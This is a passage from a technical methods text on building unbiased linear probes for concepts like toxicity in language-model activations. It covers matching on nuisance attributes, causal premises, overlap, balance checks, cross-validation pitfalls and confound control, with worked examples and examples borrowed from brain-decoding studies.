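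This is not a bias in effect estimation, because $u$ is how the concept changes the activation. It is a problem only when the estimate is used as a probe. A probe has to respond to the concept and ignore other things, and an unbiased estimate of $u$ guarantees only that it responds to the concept.

If the researcher knows $v$, she can subtract the overlap and use $w = u - cv$ as her probe. The probe's score then does not change with the nuisance, but its response to the concept falls from 1 to $1-c^2$, or 0.51 when $c$ is 0.7. The probe vector also gets shorter, so if noise is equal in all directions, the signal-to-noise ratio falls by less, about 29%. Estimating $v$ requires labels for the nuisance, as does matching on it.

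### Why a logistic probe is different

Because logistic regression looks for a direction that separates the classes, it also takes into account how activations vary within each class. This can help. Linear discriminant analysis, a relative of logistic regression with a simpler formula, uses the direction $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations within classes. In the model above, with matched data, half the texts having the nuisance, and noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the nuisance moves this probe's score by

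$$\frac{c\,\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \tfrac14(1-c^2)}$$

of the class gap. For $c = 0.7$, that is 0.62 when $\sigma$ is 1, and 0.17 when $\sigma$ is 0.2. When the noise is small, the nuisance causes most of the variation within each class, so the classes are easier to separate along a direction that avoids it.

However, a logistic probe can use a nuisance that a difference of means would ignore. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, studied the case most favourable to the probe, in which some activation entries track only the concept and are enough to classify every text correctly. They proved that a max-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, will still use other entries if those separate the classes among the examples nearest the boundary. Under mild conditions, unpenalised logistic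 regression approaches the max-margin solution with enough training.

Balanced classes do not rule this out, as four invented comments show.

| Comment | Label | Toxicity entry | Length entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild insult, long | Toxic | 1 | 1 |
| Vicious insult, short | Toxic | 3 | −1 |
| Blunt remark, short | Harmless | −1 | −1 |
| Warm praise, long | Harmless | −3 | 1 |

Each toxic comment has a harmless partner of the same length, so the matching is exact. The class means are $(2, 0)$ and $(-2, 0)$, so the difference-of-means probe gives length no weight. But the max-margin probe is proportional to $(1, 1)$, which weights length as heavily as toxicity. The two comments nearest the boundary, the mild insult and the blunt remark, differ in length, so using length increases the margin from 1 to 1.41.

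Matching balanced length across the two classes but did not remove the relation between length and severity within each class. A penalty on large weights reduces this problem because, as the penalty grows, the direction of a logistic probe trained on classes of equal size approaches the difference between the class means.

### Four premises

A researcher who matches her data and then claims that her probe's direction reflects toxicity and nothing else relies on four premises:

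1. A concept label can stand in for an assigned treatment.
2. She has matched on every nuisance that matters.
3. Toxic and harmless comments overlap on what she matches on.
4. No nuisance on her list is part of the concept or a consequence of it.

Even if all four hold, she has an estimate of $u$, and the overlap $c$ remains.

### A label that nobody assigned

An effect is a comparison between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, so the first premise needs an account of what the same comment would be without its toxicity. In *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020) give such an account for a similar problem, whether polite complaints get faster replies. Their treatment is the writer's intention, which they imagine setting by telling the writer to be polite or not. However, the reader reacts only to the politeness they perceive, and the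 analyst usually has only a label from a classifier or word list. The effect of the intention can be estimated only if writer and reader agree about politeness. In probing, the language model corresponds to the reader, and annotators usually supply the label.

The effect of the imagined instruction is ambiguous, because someone told to rewrite a comment as toxic might also make it longer and put half of it in capitals. In *The Confounder Trap*, Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) therefore distinguish the effect of assigning a label, which can include changes to other attributes of the text, from the effect of changing the property alone. Matching on length and formatting is meant to estimate the second effect.

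Toxicity also comes in several forms, which violates SUTVA's requirement that a treatment have only one form. If 90% of the toxic comments are insults and 10% are threats, $u$ is a weighted average of two directions and may detect threats poorly. Matching can make this worse if threats are harder to match than insults, because it then discards a larger share of them.

Errors in the labels are less harmful than one might expect. Let $\epsilon_0$ be the share of comments labelled toxic that are really harmless, and $\epsilon_1$ the share labelled harmless that are really toxic. Pryzant and colleagues show that, after adjustment for everything else in the text that matters, the errors shrink the effect. If the error rates are the same for all kinds of comment, the estimated effect is

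$$(1 - \epsilon_0 - \epsilon_1)\,u.$$

With error rates of 10% and 5%, every entry of the probe is 15% too small. This matters for an effect estimate, but it doesn't change the probe's direction, because all the entries shrink by the same proportion. The adjustment is still essential, because Pryzant and colleagues prove that the error can be arbitrarily large without it. For example, if annotators mark friendly swearing as toxic and the researcher has not matched on swearing, the probe will learn to detect swear words.

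The researcher can also give up the causal reading and treat the matched difference as a description of how much toxic comments differ, on average, from harmless ones of the same length and topic. This description makes sense without imagining a rewritten comment. Stuart mentions this noncausal use of matching, and most probing studies need nothing stronger. However, the researcher can then no longer claim that making a comment toxic would move its activation by $u$.

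### Nuisances nobody listed

The second premise corresponds to conditional ignorability, and it is much harder to satisfy for activations than for most outcomes. A social scientist can ignore any attribute that has no influence on her outcome. For example, the style of quotation marks in a post is unlikely to affect whether censors remove the writer's later posts. But a language model processes curly and straight quotation marks as different symbols, so its activations may differ too. If 90% of the toxic comments come from a website that uses curly quotation marks and 10% of the harmless ones do, the probe will contain $0.8$ times the direction for curly quotation marks, however well the researcher has matched on length and topic.

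In general, every unlisted nuisance $M$ adds a term $b_M v_M$ to the difference of means, where $b_M$ is the difference in $M$'s frequency between the two matched classes. There may be hundreds of these terms, and although each could be small, a probe adds them up.

However, the researcher has an advantage over the social scientist. Everything that affects the activation is in the text, so she can test any suspected nuisance attribute by measuring it in both classes. The only ones she can't test are those nobody has thought of.

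The best defence is to make a narrower claim than that the probe measures only toxicity. She can say that length and topic do not predict the label in her training data, so the difference of means did not pick them up through a correlation with the label. This requires accurate measurements of length and topic but not a complete list of nuisances. Klein similarly wants anyone who claims that a direction measures a concept to name the plausible nuisances and test for each, and he treats sensitivity to all others as unknown. With a logistic probe, even the narrower claim needs a test on the trained probe, because of cases like the four comments above.

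### Overlap when the label is in the text

Matching on the whole text satisfies the second premise, because the text includes every nuisance, listed or not, but it violates the third. Gui and Veitch (2022) point out in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* that when the treatment is a property of the text, the text determines it completely. Two identical comments are either both toxic or both harmless, so $P(T=1 \mid \text{text})$ is always 0 or 1, and no toxic comment has a harmless match with the same text.

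Matching on an embedding of the text makes the problem less absolute but does not remove it. Neubrander and colleagues give a bound that shows how quickly overlap disappears as the embedding reveals more about the label. Let $e$ be the probability that a text is toxic given its embedding, and let $R$ be the error rate of the best possible classifier that uses the embedding. Then, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and one half,

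$$P(\alpha \le e \le 1-\alpha) \le \frac{R}{\alpha}.$$

Even the best classifier errs with probability at least $\alpha$ on each text in this middle range, so the range cannot contain more than $R/\alpha$ of the texts. If a classifier can identify toxic comments from their embeddings with 98% accuracy, at most 20% of the comments have a probability of being toxic between 0.1 and 0.9. The researcher must either discard nearly everything else or accept distant matches. The comments that match well tend to be borderline cases, which weakens the concept in the probe, as in the previous section's hostility example.

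Gui and Veitch's solution is to divide the text, in principle, into three parts, one that depends only on the treatment, one that depends only on other properties, and one that depends on both. They discard the first part and adjust for the other two. This gives a controlled direct effect, which is the effect of changing the treatment while holding fixed everything in the text that other properties help to determine.

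The method trains a language model to predict the outcome from the text, once as if the text were treated and once as if it were untreated, and adjusts only for these two predictions. Words that reveal the treatment but have no other influence on the outcome should drop out of the adjustment without anyone having to identify them by hand. In simulations with 10,685 music reviews, the average error was between 0.002 and 0.114 for true effects of 0 or 1, while a method that used only the predicted outcomes was off by as much as 0.56. The 95% confidence intervals were still too narrow and contained the true effect in only 57% to 87% of runs.

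The approach does not transfer well to probing because it assumes that the words expressing the treatment affect the outcome only through the reader's perception of the treatment. Reply time may depend only on whether the reader perceives a complaint, but an activation depends on the exact words. Predicting the activation requires the whole text, including any insults, so the predictions would again reveal the label.

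Removing the label from the embedding afterwards causes a different problem. LEACE, a concept-erasure method, changes the vectors so that no linear classifier can recover the concept from them. But a confounder by definition also predicts the treatment, so erasing everything that predicts the treatment erases part of the confounder. Neubrander and colleagues tested this in 1,000 simulations with topic models and a true effect of 0.5. After erasure, the estimate was off by 0.110, the same as with no adjustment.

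For matching, erasure can be worse than doing nothing. Suppose an embedding has only two entries, the first equal to 1 for toxic comments and the second equal to 1 for political comments, and that 80% of the toxic comments and 25% of the harmless ones are political. Erasure leaves only the combination $0.55 \times \text{toxic} - \text{political}$, which averages −0.25 in both classes. A toxic political comment has the value −0.45, a harmless political one −1 and a harmless unpolitical one 0, so the nearest harmless partner for a toxic political comment is an unpolitical one. The other toxic comments are also nearest to harmless unpolitical ones, so if the researcher can reuse partners, the matched harmless class contains no political comments.

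Neubrander and colleagues instead remove the words that define the treatment before computing the representation. Without "loved" and "hated", the reviews "I loved this book!" and "I hated this movie!" differ only in the product. Neubrander and colleagues prove that overlap still holds if the remaining text gives no information about the treatment once the confounders are known. In the topic simulations, deleting the words reduced the error of a weighting estimate from 0.090 to 0.009. The share of documents with an estimated probability of treatment below 0.1 or above 0.9 fell from 99.98% to 1.7%.

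A researcher who removes insults this way would use the shortened comments only to choose the pairs, then run the language model on the original comments. Replacing the insults with blanks would keep the sentences closer to normal, but the blanks would reveal the label if only toxic comments had them.

Deleting words works only if the concept and the nuisances appear in different words. Daoud, Jerzak and Johansson (2022), in *Conceptualizing Treatment Leakage in Text-based Causal Inference*, call this condition separability. To show why it matters, they simulated documents in which some paragraphs reflected the treatment and others a hidden confounder, with a true effect of 5.

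| Adjustment for text | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| None | −2.3 |
| Whole documents | −7.0 |
| Documents without the treatment paragraphs | 3.5 |
| Documents without the treatment paragraphs and some confounder paragraphs | −2.9 |

Adjusting for the whole text was worse than not adjusting for it at all, and removing too much text was about as bad as not adjusting. These are single estimates with wide margins (the 3.5 has a 95% interval from 1.2 to 5.8), but the differences between the good and bad estimates are too large to be noise. Daoud and colleagues knew which paragraphs to remove because they had generated them. In toxic text, the hostility can plausibly be separated from the rest when it consists of a few insults, but sarcasm or contempt can run through every sentence, leaving no separate passage to remove.

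None of this arises if the researcher matches only on measured attributes such as length, topic and formatting, since a comment's length does not determine whether it is toxic. But the second premise is then weaker, because she may miss other nuisances. Matching on more of the text would catch more of them, but it would also bring her closer to matching on the label itself.

### Nuisances that are part of the concept

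The fourth premise comes from the backdoor criterion, a standard rule in causal inference. As Keith and colleagues describe it, the analyst may not adjust for anything that the treatment causes, so posts used for matching have to predate the treatment. In a probing dataset, if hostility leads people to write in capitals, matching on capitals removes one of the ways hostility appears in the text.

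Matching on something that both the concept and another variable affect can even create a new nuisance. Suppose a forum's moderators remove toxic comments and spam. If a researcher matches toxic and non-toxic comments on whether they were removed, every removed non-toxic comment will be spam. Her probe would then partly learn to tell spam from ordinary writing, even if spam was no more common among the non-toxic comments before matching.

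Negation is a harder case, because it is partly how people express negative sentiment. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) separates features that researchers often call spurious into two kinds, irrelevant and necessary. A director's name in a film review is irrelevant, because changing it doesn't affect the correct label. The "not" in "not good" is necessary, because changing it does affect the label, although it isn't enough to determine the label by itself.

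They define both using two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that changing the feature would change the label in an example that has both. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label in an example that has neither. The director's name scores low on both probabilities, while "not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency.

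Balancing the data affects the two kinds of feature differently. It makes the director's name independent of the label, as it would be without biased data collection, and a good classifier should then perform equally well whatever the name. Joshi and colleagues argue that balancing does not produce this invariance for negation, and a classifier that ignored negation would be wrong about "not good".

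Changing a word can change a text's label even when the word is equally common in positive and negative texts. Suppose a dataset consists of "good", "not bad", "bad" and "not good" in equal numbers. The words "not", "good" and "bad" each occur in half of the positive texts and half of the negative ones, so no single word predicts the label. Yet adding or removing "not" always reverses it. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) makes the same general point with a similar toy example. It also makes the converse point, that a word can predict the label in a dataset even though changing the word would never change the label.

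In the Amazon reviews, an unmatched probe for negative sentiment contains $0.34v$, where $v$ is the direction for negation. If the difference in negation comes only from how someone collected the reviews, this term is bias. If dissatisfied reviewers use more negation because they are dissatisfied, the term is part of the effect of sentiment, and matching removes it. The activations are identical in both cases, so measuring them cannot show which description is right, and the researcher has to decide what she wants the probe to detect.

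Matching on negation is reasonable if she does not want the probe to treat "not" as a sign of dislike. The matched data still contain "not good" among the negatives and "not bad" among the positives, and a linear probe can classify both correctly if the model has already combined the words into an overall sentiment. But deleting "not" can change the meaning, so she should not expect the score to stay the same. A fairer test removes the negation and keeps the meaning, as Klein does by changing "doesn't work" to "fails". Matching also shrinks the dataset. With 1,000 reviews in each class, she gets 300 pairs with negation and 360 without, and discards 340 of the 640 negative reviews that contain negation.

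Group names cause a similar problem for toxicity probes. A researcher does not want a probe that flags every comment about Muslims or gay people, yet the name can be part of what makes a comment toxic. Klein swapped group names in comments and asked two language models to judge whether anything else had changed. Both models accepted only 13% of the swaps in one direction and 29% in the other, mostly because the new comment made a different claim. For instance, replacing "gay" with "straight" in a sentence about a baker who discriminates against a gay couple changes the sentence's meaning.

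Matching does not require any swaps. The researcher pairs a toxic comment that mentions Muslims with a harmless comment that also mentions them. This does not remove hostility towards the group from the probe either. To see why, add a term $TNz$ to the model, where $N$ is now a mention of the group and $z$ is whatever is specific to attacks on it. If a share $q$ of the matched pairs mention the group, the difference of means is

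$$u + qz.$$

The direction $v$ for a mere mention drops out, while $z$ stays in proportion to how many of the pairs mention the group.

This reply fails if the target concept is hostility towards a group. Comments that mention no group can then never be positive, so they have no overlap with the positives. The researcher can still compare hostile and harmless comments that all mention a group, but the resulting probe learns only to tell those apart, and she would have to test separately how it scores other comments.

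## Checking balance and the effects of discarding examples

After matching toxic comments with harmless ones, a researcher still has to check that the two groups are alike, because every method described so far can leave differences. She also needs to know how many comments she discarded and what kinds they were.

### Three measures of balance

For a numerical covariate such as length, the usual measure is the standardised mean difference,

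$$d = \frac{\bar{X}_T - \bar{X}_C}{s},$$

where $\bar{X}_T$ and $\bar{X}_C$ are the average lengths of the toxic and harmless comments, and $s$ is the standard deviation among the toxic comments before matching. Matching often narrows the range of lengths, so recomputing $s$ afterwards would change $d$ even if the difference in words stayed the same.

In the earlier example with comments of 0 to 200 words, $s$ is 47 words, and $d$ is $66.7/47 = 1.41$ without matching. With matching, $d$ falls to 0.47 with two length bins, 0.15 with four and 0.03 with ten. By a common rule of thumb, values up to 0.25 are acceptable. Matching with four bins would meet that limit, but length alone still had an AUROC of 0.55, so someone training a probe may want a stricter one.

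Two groups can have the same average length and still differ, for instance if the toxic comments are all very short or very long and the harmless ones are in between. The $L_1$ distance compares whole distributions. King, Lucas and Nielsen (2017), in *The Balance-Sample Size Frontier in Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, define it as

$$L_1 = \frac{1}{2}\sum_s |f_s - g_s|,$$

where $f_s$ and $g_s$ are the shares of toxic and harmless comments in cell $s$. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if no cell contains both classes. In the four-cell example of length and topic, it is $\frac{1}{2}(0.10 + 0.40 + 0.45 + 0.15) = 0.55$ before matching. With classes of equal size, a classifier that knew only a comment's cell could be right $(1 + L_1)/2$ of the time, or 77.5% here.

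Coarsened exact matching (CEM) makes $L_1$ zero on the cells it uses for matching, so the researcher has to compute $L_1$ on different cells. If she matches the comments of 0 to 200 words on two length bins, $L_1$ is zero for those bins but 0.33 when she sorts the same comments into four bins. To avoid choosing bins by hand, King and colleagues compute $L_1$ in the unmatched data for many random choices of bins and use the median.

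Neither measure is convenient for thousands of words. For a single word, the researcher can compute the mutual information between its presence $W$ and the label $T$,

$$I(W;T) = \sum_{w,t} P(w,t)\,\log_2 \frac{P(w,t)}{P(w)\,P(t)}.$$

The mutual information between a word's presence and the class is 0 bits if the word is equally common in both classes, and 1 bit if it identifies the class perfectly and the classes are the same size. Negation in the Amazon reviews, which appears in 64% of one class and 30% of the other, has 0.085 bits. A researcher can rank the vocabulary by mutual information before and after matching. Insults should stay near the top because they express the concept, while "football" should drop.

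Small values are hard to interpret. With 450 pairs and 10,000 words unrelated to the label, the highest-ranking word will typically reach about 0.01 bits by chance. A word that occurs in 55% of the texts in one class and 45% in the other has only 0.007 bits, yet 400 independent words like this were enough to classify 98% of texts correctly in the earlier overlap example. The ranking is therefore useful for finding a few strong differences, but it can easily miss many weak ones that together separate the classes.

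### Checks that the matching did not optimise

A matching procedure usually does well on the quantity it minimises, so checking balance with a different measure is more informative. One option is a string kernel, which compares texts by the character sequences they share, including spaces and punctuation. A simple version counts every sequence of five characters and takes the cosine similarity of the counts. "Not bad, good" and "not good, bad" contain the same words, so the cosine similarity of their word counts is 1. Each has nine five-character sequences, but they share only one, so their string kernel similarity is 0.11.

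If matching on topics has worked, matched pairs of toxic and harmless comments should have a higher average string similarity than random pairs. This comparison does not show whether the remaining differences are consistent across pairs. For example, if every harmless comment ends with a full stop and no toxic one does, string similarity hardly changes, but a probe could use the full stop to tell the two classes apart.

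Reading pairs can reveal such patterns. Earlier, human raters judged whether matched news articles covered the same event. For a probing dataset, the reader should instead ask what differs besides the concept, and whether it usually differs in the same way. A small random sample is enough to find common problems. For example, a flaw that affects one pair in ten has a 96% chance of appearing at least once in 30 randomly chosen pairs.

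### Why a significance test is a poor check

Many researchers test whether a covariate still differs significantly between the matched groups, and they accept the match if it does not. But a significance test depends on the sample size as well as on the difference. For two groups of $n$ comments with equal spread, the $t$ statistic is

$$t = d\sqrt{n/2}.$$

Suppose toxic comments are longer than non-toxic ones by 0.2 standard deviations ($d = 0.2$). With 1,000 comments per class, $t$ is 4.5, above the usual threshold of about 2. If the researcher discards 900 comments from each class at random, $t$ falls to about 1.4 and the data pass the test. The expected difference in length is still 0.2 standard deviations, and a difference-of-means probe will give length the same weight on average.

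The test also asks about the populations behind the two groups, whereas the researcher can directly measure the imbalance in the comments she has.

### A classifier that sees only the nuisances

For a probing dataset, the most direct check is to train a classifier to predict the label from length, topic and formatting alone. If the classes are balanced on these attributes, the classifier's accuracy on held-out comments should be about 50%. The classifier should be flexible, such as an ensemble of decision trees, because a linear one could miss a pattern in which every toxic comment is either long and political or short and unpolitical.

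Neuroscientists use similar checks in brain decoding, where they train classifiers to predict what a person sees or does from brain scans. In *The Same Analysis Approach*, Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2018) recommend repeating the main analysis on other inputs with the same classifier and the same method of splitting the data. For a probe, this means replacing the activations with inputs for which the researcher can predict the result.

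| Input in place of the activations | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nuisance attributes | 50% |
| Random vectors | 50% on average |
| The label itself, coded as a number | 100% |

A simpler, separate test can miss differences that the classifier finds. In one of Görgen and colleagues' examples, participants pressed a button 12 times per run with the left hand and three times with the right, and the researchers averaged the brain responses for each hand. A linear classifier could apparently tell the hands apart from whole-brain activity within two seconds of the press, before the blood-flow response could have developed.

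The classifier had relied on a difference in noise. Averages over three presses have twice the standard deviation of averages over 12, so even with equal means, a threshold placed to one side of the mean can classify 58% of cases correctly. When the researchers averaged 12 presses for each hand, no cluster in the first two seconds remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

Probes that use the average activation over all tokens could have the same problem, because averages over short comments are noisier than averages over long ones. Length can therefore affect these probes through the spread of the activations, even if no entry of the activation vector tracks length directly.

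Rane, de Man and colleagues (2022) used the approach in *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse*. Sex and recruitment site were confounds, and both predicted alcohol misuse before correction. Counterbalancing, which makes each confound equally common in the two classes, reduced these predictions to chance, but it does not remove information about sex or site from the scans. Similarly, a separate probe for length will still work on matched comments, which does not mean that the matching failed.

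A result near 50% can also be due to too little data. With 450 pairs, the standard error of the accuracy is about 1.7 percentage points, so 52% is compatible with either perfect balance or a small imbalance. The classifier also learns less from fewer examples, so this check, like the significance test, becomes easier to pass as the researcher discards comments. She can control for this by running the check on a random sample of the unmatched comments that is the same size as the matched set. If accuracy is 77% on that sample and 50% after matching, the drop is due to better balance.

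### Keeping pairs in one fold

Cross-validation splits the data into parts, called folds, and tests the classifier on each fold after training it on the others. With matched data, this can make accuracy fall below chance.

Consider a cell with ten toxic and ten harmless comments. A classifier given only the nuisances cannot distinguish the 20 comments, so it predicts whichever label is more common in its training data. Holding out one toxic comment leaves nine toxic and ten harmless ones, so the classifier wrongly predicts "harmless". The reverse happens with each held-out harmless comment, so accuracy is 0%. Görgen and colleagues trace this problem to a 1995 paper by Ron Kohavi. It is less extreme with larger folds, but expected accuracy is still only 33% if the researcher holds out four randomly chosen comments at a time.

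The researcher can avoid this by putting both members of a pair in the same fold. Holding out a toxic comment then also removes its harmless partner from the training data, which leaves nine comments of each kind, and the classifier is right half the time. The same rule protects the real probe, because if the two members of a pair are near copies and only one is in the training data, the probe learns the wrong label for the other.

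Toxic comments that share a harmless partner belong in the same fold. These groups can become very large if the matching reuses partners freely, as in the study of conference reviews, which used one paper as a partner 55 times.

Görgen and colleagues found a related problem in a standard experimental design. A participant performs tasks A and B once in each of four runs, with A first in two runs and B first in the other two. Suppose the scanner records 10 for whichever task comes first and 20 for the second. Both tasks average 15, so a $t$-test finds no difference. But if the researcher holds out a run in which A came first, A averages 16.7 in the remaining three runs and B averages 13.3. A classifier trained on those three runs learns that high values mean A, so it misclassifies both tasks in the held-out run.

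The same happens in every fold, so accuracy is 0%. Running the classifier on the order of the tasks instead of the brain data also gives 0%, which identifies task order as the cause. If the researcher holds out two runs with opposite orders, accuracy returns to 50%. She therefore has to preserve balance in every training and test set, not just in the whole dataset.

### Balance against sample size

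Discarding the worst matches improves balance but leaves fewer examples. King and colleagues compute the frontier, which is the lowest imbalance achievable at each sample size, instead of adjusting the settings by hand until balance and sample size both look acceptable.

Trying every subset is impossible, because even 300 units have $2^{300}$ subsets. But for some measures of imbalance, such as the average distance from each unit to the nearest unit in the other group, a simple procedure finds the frontier exactly. The researcher computes these distances once, then repeatedly drops the unit with the largest distance.

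For example, take three toxic comments of 20, 60 and 150 words and three harmless ones of 25, 70 and 90.

| Comments kept | Average distance to the nearest comment of the other class |
|---|---|
| All six | 20 words |
| Without the toxic comment of 150 words | 12 words |
| Also without the harmless comment of 90 words | 7.5 words |
| Only the comments of 20 and 25 words | 5 words |

The researcher never has to rematch, because a dropped comment cannot be the nearest neighbour of one that stays. If it were, its own distance could not be larger than that of the comment that stays, so it would not have been the worst match. (Comments with tied distances drop out together.)

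The example also shows why she should check signed differences. With four comments left, the average distance within pairs is only 7.5 words, but the harmless comment is longer in both pairs, so the differences don't cancel out and the harmless comments are 7.5 words longer on average.

A researcher who sorts comments into cells doesn't need a frontier, because CEM's weights already remove all imbalance between the cells. For this reason, the software documentation from IQSS, a social science institute at Harvard, recommends CEM over a frontier based on $L_1$.

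The cost of discarding examples depends mainly on the smaller class. The variance of a difference in means is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n_T} + \frac{1}{n_C}.$$

Discarding 9,000 of 10,000 harmless comments while keeping all 1,000 toxic ones increases the standard error by only 35%. Cutting each class from 1,000 comments to 450, as in the four-cell example, increases it by 49%.

In that example, the difference-of-means probe had a weight of 0.3 on length and 0.55 on politics before matching. If the two directions are orthogonal and have length 1, these weights contribute $0.3^2 + 0.55^2 = 0.39$ to the probe's squared error. Matching removes this error but increases the error from random noise by 0.0024 times the noise variance of a single activation, summed over all its entries. Matching therefore reduces the total error if that variance is below about 160. Noise also tends to do less damage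 than an equally large error from length or politics, because it is spread over thousands of directions instead of pointing consistently towards either one.

Social scientists usually choose a point on the frontier without looking at the outcome, so that they cannot pick the match that favours their hypothesis. Someone training probes can instead try several sample sizes and compare the resulting probes on held-out data, provided that she keeps a separate set for the final test.

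### A different population of positives

Discarding examples also changes what the remaining ones represent. When an analyst drops treated units that have no good match, she no longer estimates the ATT for all treated units. King and colleagues call the new quantity the feasible ATT, and relate the two by

$$\text{ATT} = \frac{N_f\,\text{ATT}_f + N_{nf}\,\text{ATT}_{nf}}{N},$$

where $f$ marks the $N_f$ treated units with good matches and $nf$ the $N_{nf}$ without. The effect on the second group may be quite different, and the matched data contain no information about it.

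In the four-cell example, long political comments made up 50% of the toxic comments before pairing and 11% afterwards. This drop can matter if toxicity changes the activations differently in different cells. Suppose that toxic comments in the other three cells contain insults, which raise one activation entry by 1, while those in the long political cell express sustained contempt, which raises another entry by 1.

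If the researcher keeps all the toxic comments and weights the harmless ones, the probe is $(0.5, 0.5)$. Insults and contempt both score 0.5, above the midpoint threshold of 0.25. After pairing, the probe is $(0.89, 0.11)$ and the threshold is 0.40. Insults score 0.89 and contempt only 0.11, so the probe misses every contemptuous comment. It still detects 89% of the toxic comments in a matched test set, but only 50% of the original ones.

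Weighting avoids this change, though it reduces the effective sample size, as described earlier. The researcher can also weight both classes towards the mixture of comments she expects the probe to encounter. If she discards comments, she should test the probe on the discarded toxic ones, which would reveal the problem.

### Subsampling in brain decoding

Discarding examples can also make a classifier look better than it is. In *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, Snoek, Miletić and Scholte trained linear classifiers to predict gender from the brain scans of 217 people. Men's brains are larger on average, and brain size alone predicted gender with an F1 score of about 0.8 (chance is 0.5). The researchers wanted to know whether the scans contained information about gender beyond brain size, and they expected performance to fall once they controlled for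 size.

They first dropped participants until the correlation between brain size and gender was no longer significant at $p = 0.1$. This removed 46% of the participants for one type of scan and 40% for the other. Performance was expected to fall, but it did not, and it often rose.

The stopping rule was itself a significance test, which is lenient with a sample this small. With the 117 people who remained for the first type of scan, a correlation of up to 0.15 would pass, equivalent to a difference in brain size of about 0.3 standard deviations. Leftover confounding might help explain why performance did not fall, but it would not explain why performance rose.

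Snoek and colleagues argue that classifiers perform better after subsampling because it tends to remove the people who are hardest to classify. They demonstrated this with a simulated one-feature dataset, chosen from 1,000 because it showed the largest effect. Subsampling raised accuracy from 59% to 80%, and the classifier got 75% of the rejected cases wrong but only 20% of the retained ones. In the brain data too, it classified retained participants correctly more often than rejected ones. They conclude that the higher performance is a bias, because it does not extend to the people who were removed.

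They also tested confound regression, which keeps every participant, predicts each feature of the scans from brain size and subtracts the prediction. When they did this once for the whole dataset, performance sometimes fell significantly below chance. The cause is similar to that in the example with the nine and ten comments. The regression leaves the features less correlated with gender than random data would be. If a feature's correlation with gender is close to zero across the whole dataset, a positive correlation in the training data must be offset by a negative one in the test data. The effect grows with the number of features and the strength of the confound. In simulated data without any signal, accuracy fell to 0% with 1,000 features and a confound that matched the label perfectly.

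Fitting the regression on the training data alone, then applying it to both the training and test data, removed this bias. Performance was lower than without any control but still above chance. In the 2019 published version, the researchers conclude that only this method, of those they tested, appeared to control for confounds properly.

Rane and colleagues found that non-linear classifiers could still detect confounds after linear regression was used to remove them. They preferred counterbalancing, but dropping between 100 and 250 training examples made their main result non-significant, so they repeated examples from the smaller group instead.

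Regression can also remove part of the concept. In the simple model of activations from the previous section, with label and nuisance each present in half the texts and a difference $b$ in the nuisance's frequency between the classes, regressing the activations on the nuisance alone leaves a difference of means of

$$(1 - b^2)\,u.$$

The direction is correct because $v$ has dropped out, but at $b = 0.8$ the concept's effect is only 36% of its original size, so noise can obscure it more easily. Exact matching would keep the effect at full size but discard 80% of the examples.

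The bias from subsampling should usually be smaller for language-model probes. Matching in cells discards surplus comments at random within each cell, so it does not favour easy comments there, but it may still change the proportions of the cells. If a probe correctly classifies 70% of long political comments and 90% of all others, its accuracy in the four-cell example is 84.5% on the original data and 87.8% on the matched data, although the probe is the same. Nearest-neighbour matching with a caliper selects individual comments, so it is more likely to cause the bias that Snoek and colleagues describe. Their warning about regression on the whole dataset, however, applies fully to probes, because activations have thousands of entries and probing datasets often have fewer texts.

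### Balancing only the test set

The researcher can also balance only the test set and leave the training data as they are. Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022), in *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, build a test set in which target and confound are nearly independent. They start with the whole dataset and remove people four at a time, favouring those with over-represented combinations of target and confound, until the fifth of the data that will be the test set remains. The people removed form the training set.

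They used this to test whether brain activity predicts fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, or only age. Age and fluid intelligence had a correlation of −0.67 in the data. On ordinary test sets, the average error was 4.10 points, compared with 6.05 after shuffling the scores. On balanced test sets, the error was 4.31 points, which was not significantly better than the 4.60 after shuffling. Balancing hardly changed the error itself, so the researchers could see this result only by recomputing the chance level on the balanced test sets. Predictions of age, with head movement as the confound, remained better than chance in the same check, with an error of 6.5 years compared with 15.2 for shuffled ages.

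The method should transfer well to language-model probes because it requires no assumptions about how the activations encode the nuisance. The toxicity probe described in the background section, which learned length, was right 80% of the time on comments from its own source. On a test set where half the comments in each class are long, it would flag all the long comments and be right 50% of the time.

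A balanced test set reveals such a probe but does not repair it, and setting the test examples aside can make the training data slightly worse. A test set with 25 toxic and 25 harmless comments from each of the four cells would use half of the 50 long political harmless comments. Among the long political comments left for training, the toxic share would rise from 91% to 95%. Repeated test sets would also have to draw their long political harmless comments from the same 50. Chyzhyk and colleagues warn that with a very strong confound, the procedure may select the same test set every time, so they recommend measuring the overlap. Their test sets shared between 27% and 36% of their members, compared with the 20% expected from random selection.

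## Experiments with probes trained on matched or decorrelated data

A balanced test set can expose a probe that relies on a nuisance, but improving the probe requires changing the training data or the training method. In the most detailed experiments on this, researchers label every text for the concept and one nuisance, then sample training sets with a chosen correlation between the two instead of matching texts. This isolates the effect of balance on a probe, but leaves out other parts of matching, such as finding texts that match on several attributes at once and losing those that have no match.

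### Sampling at a chosen correlation

Kumar and colleagues, who proved that a max-margin probe can use a nuisance it does not need, also looked for this effect in real text. They removed a concept from activations with null-space projection, which trains a probe for the concept, deletes the probe's direction from every activation, and repeats both steps many times. If the probes rely only on the concept, a classifier for some other property should still work afterward.

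In one test, that classifier had to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept to remove was the presence of negation words. The researchers trained the classifier only on examples that were alike in whether they contained negation words, so that it would not use negation. Projection reduced the classifier to guessing when negation and contradiction were correlated in the probes' training data, at any strength they tried, but not when the two were uncorrelated. The negation probes had evidently picked up contradiction as well. The evidence is indirect, because small errors add up over many rounds of projection. On a synthetic dataset, the classifier ended up guessing at every correlation, though it took fewer rounds at higher ones.

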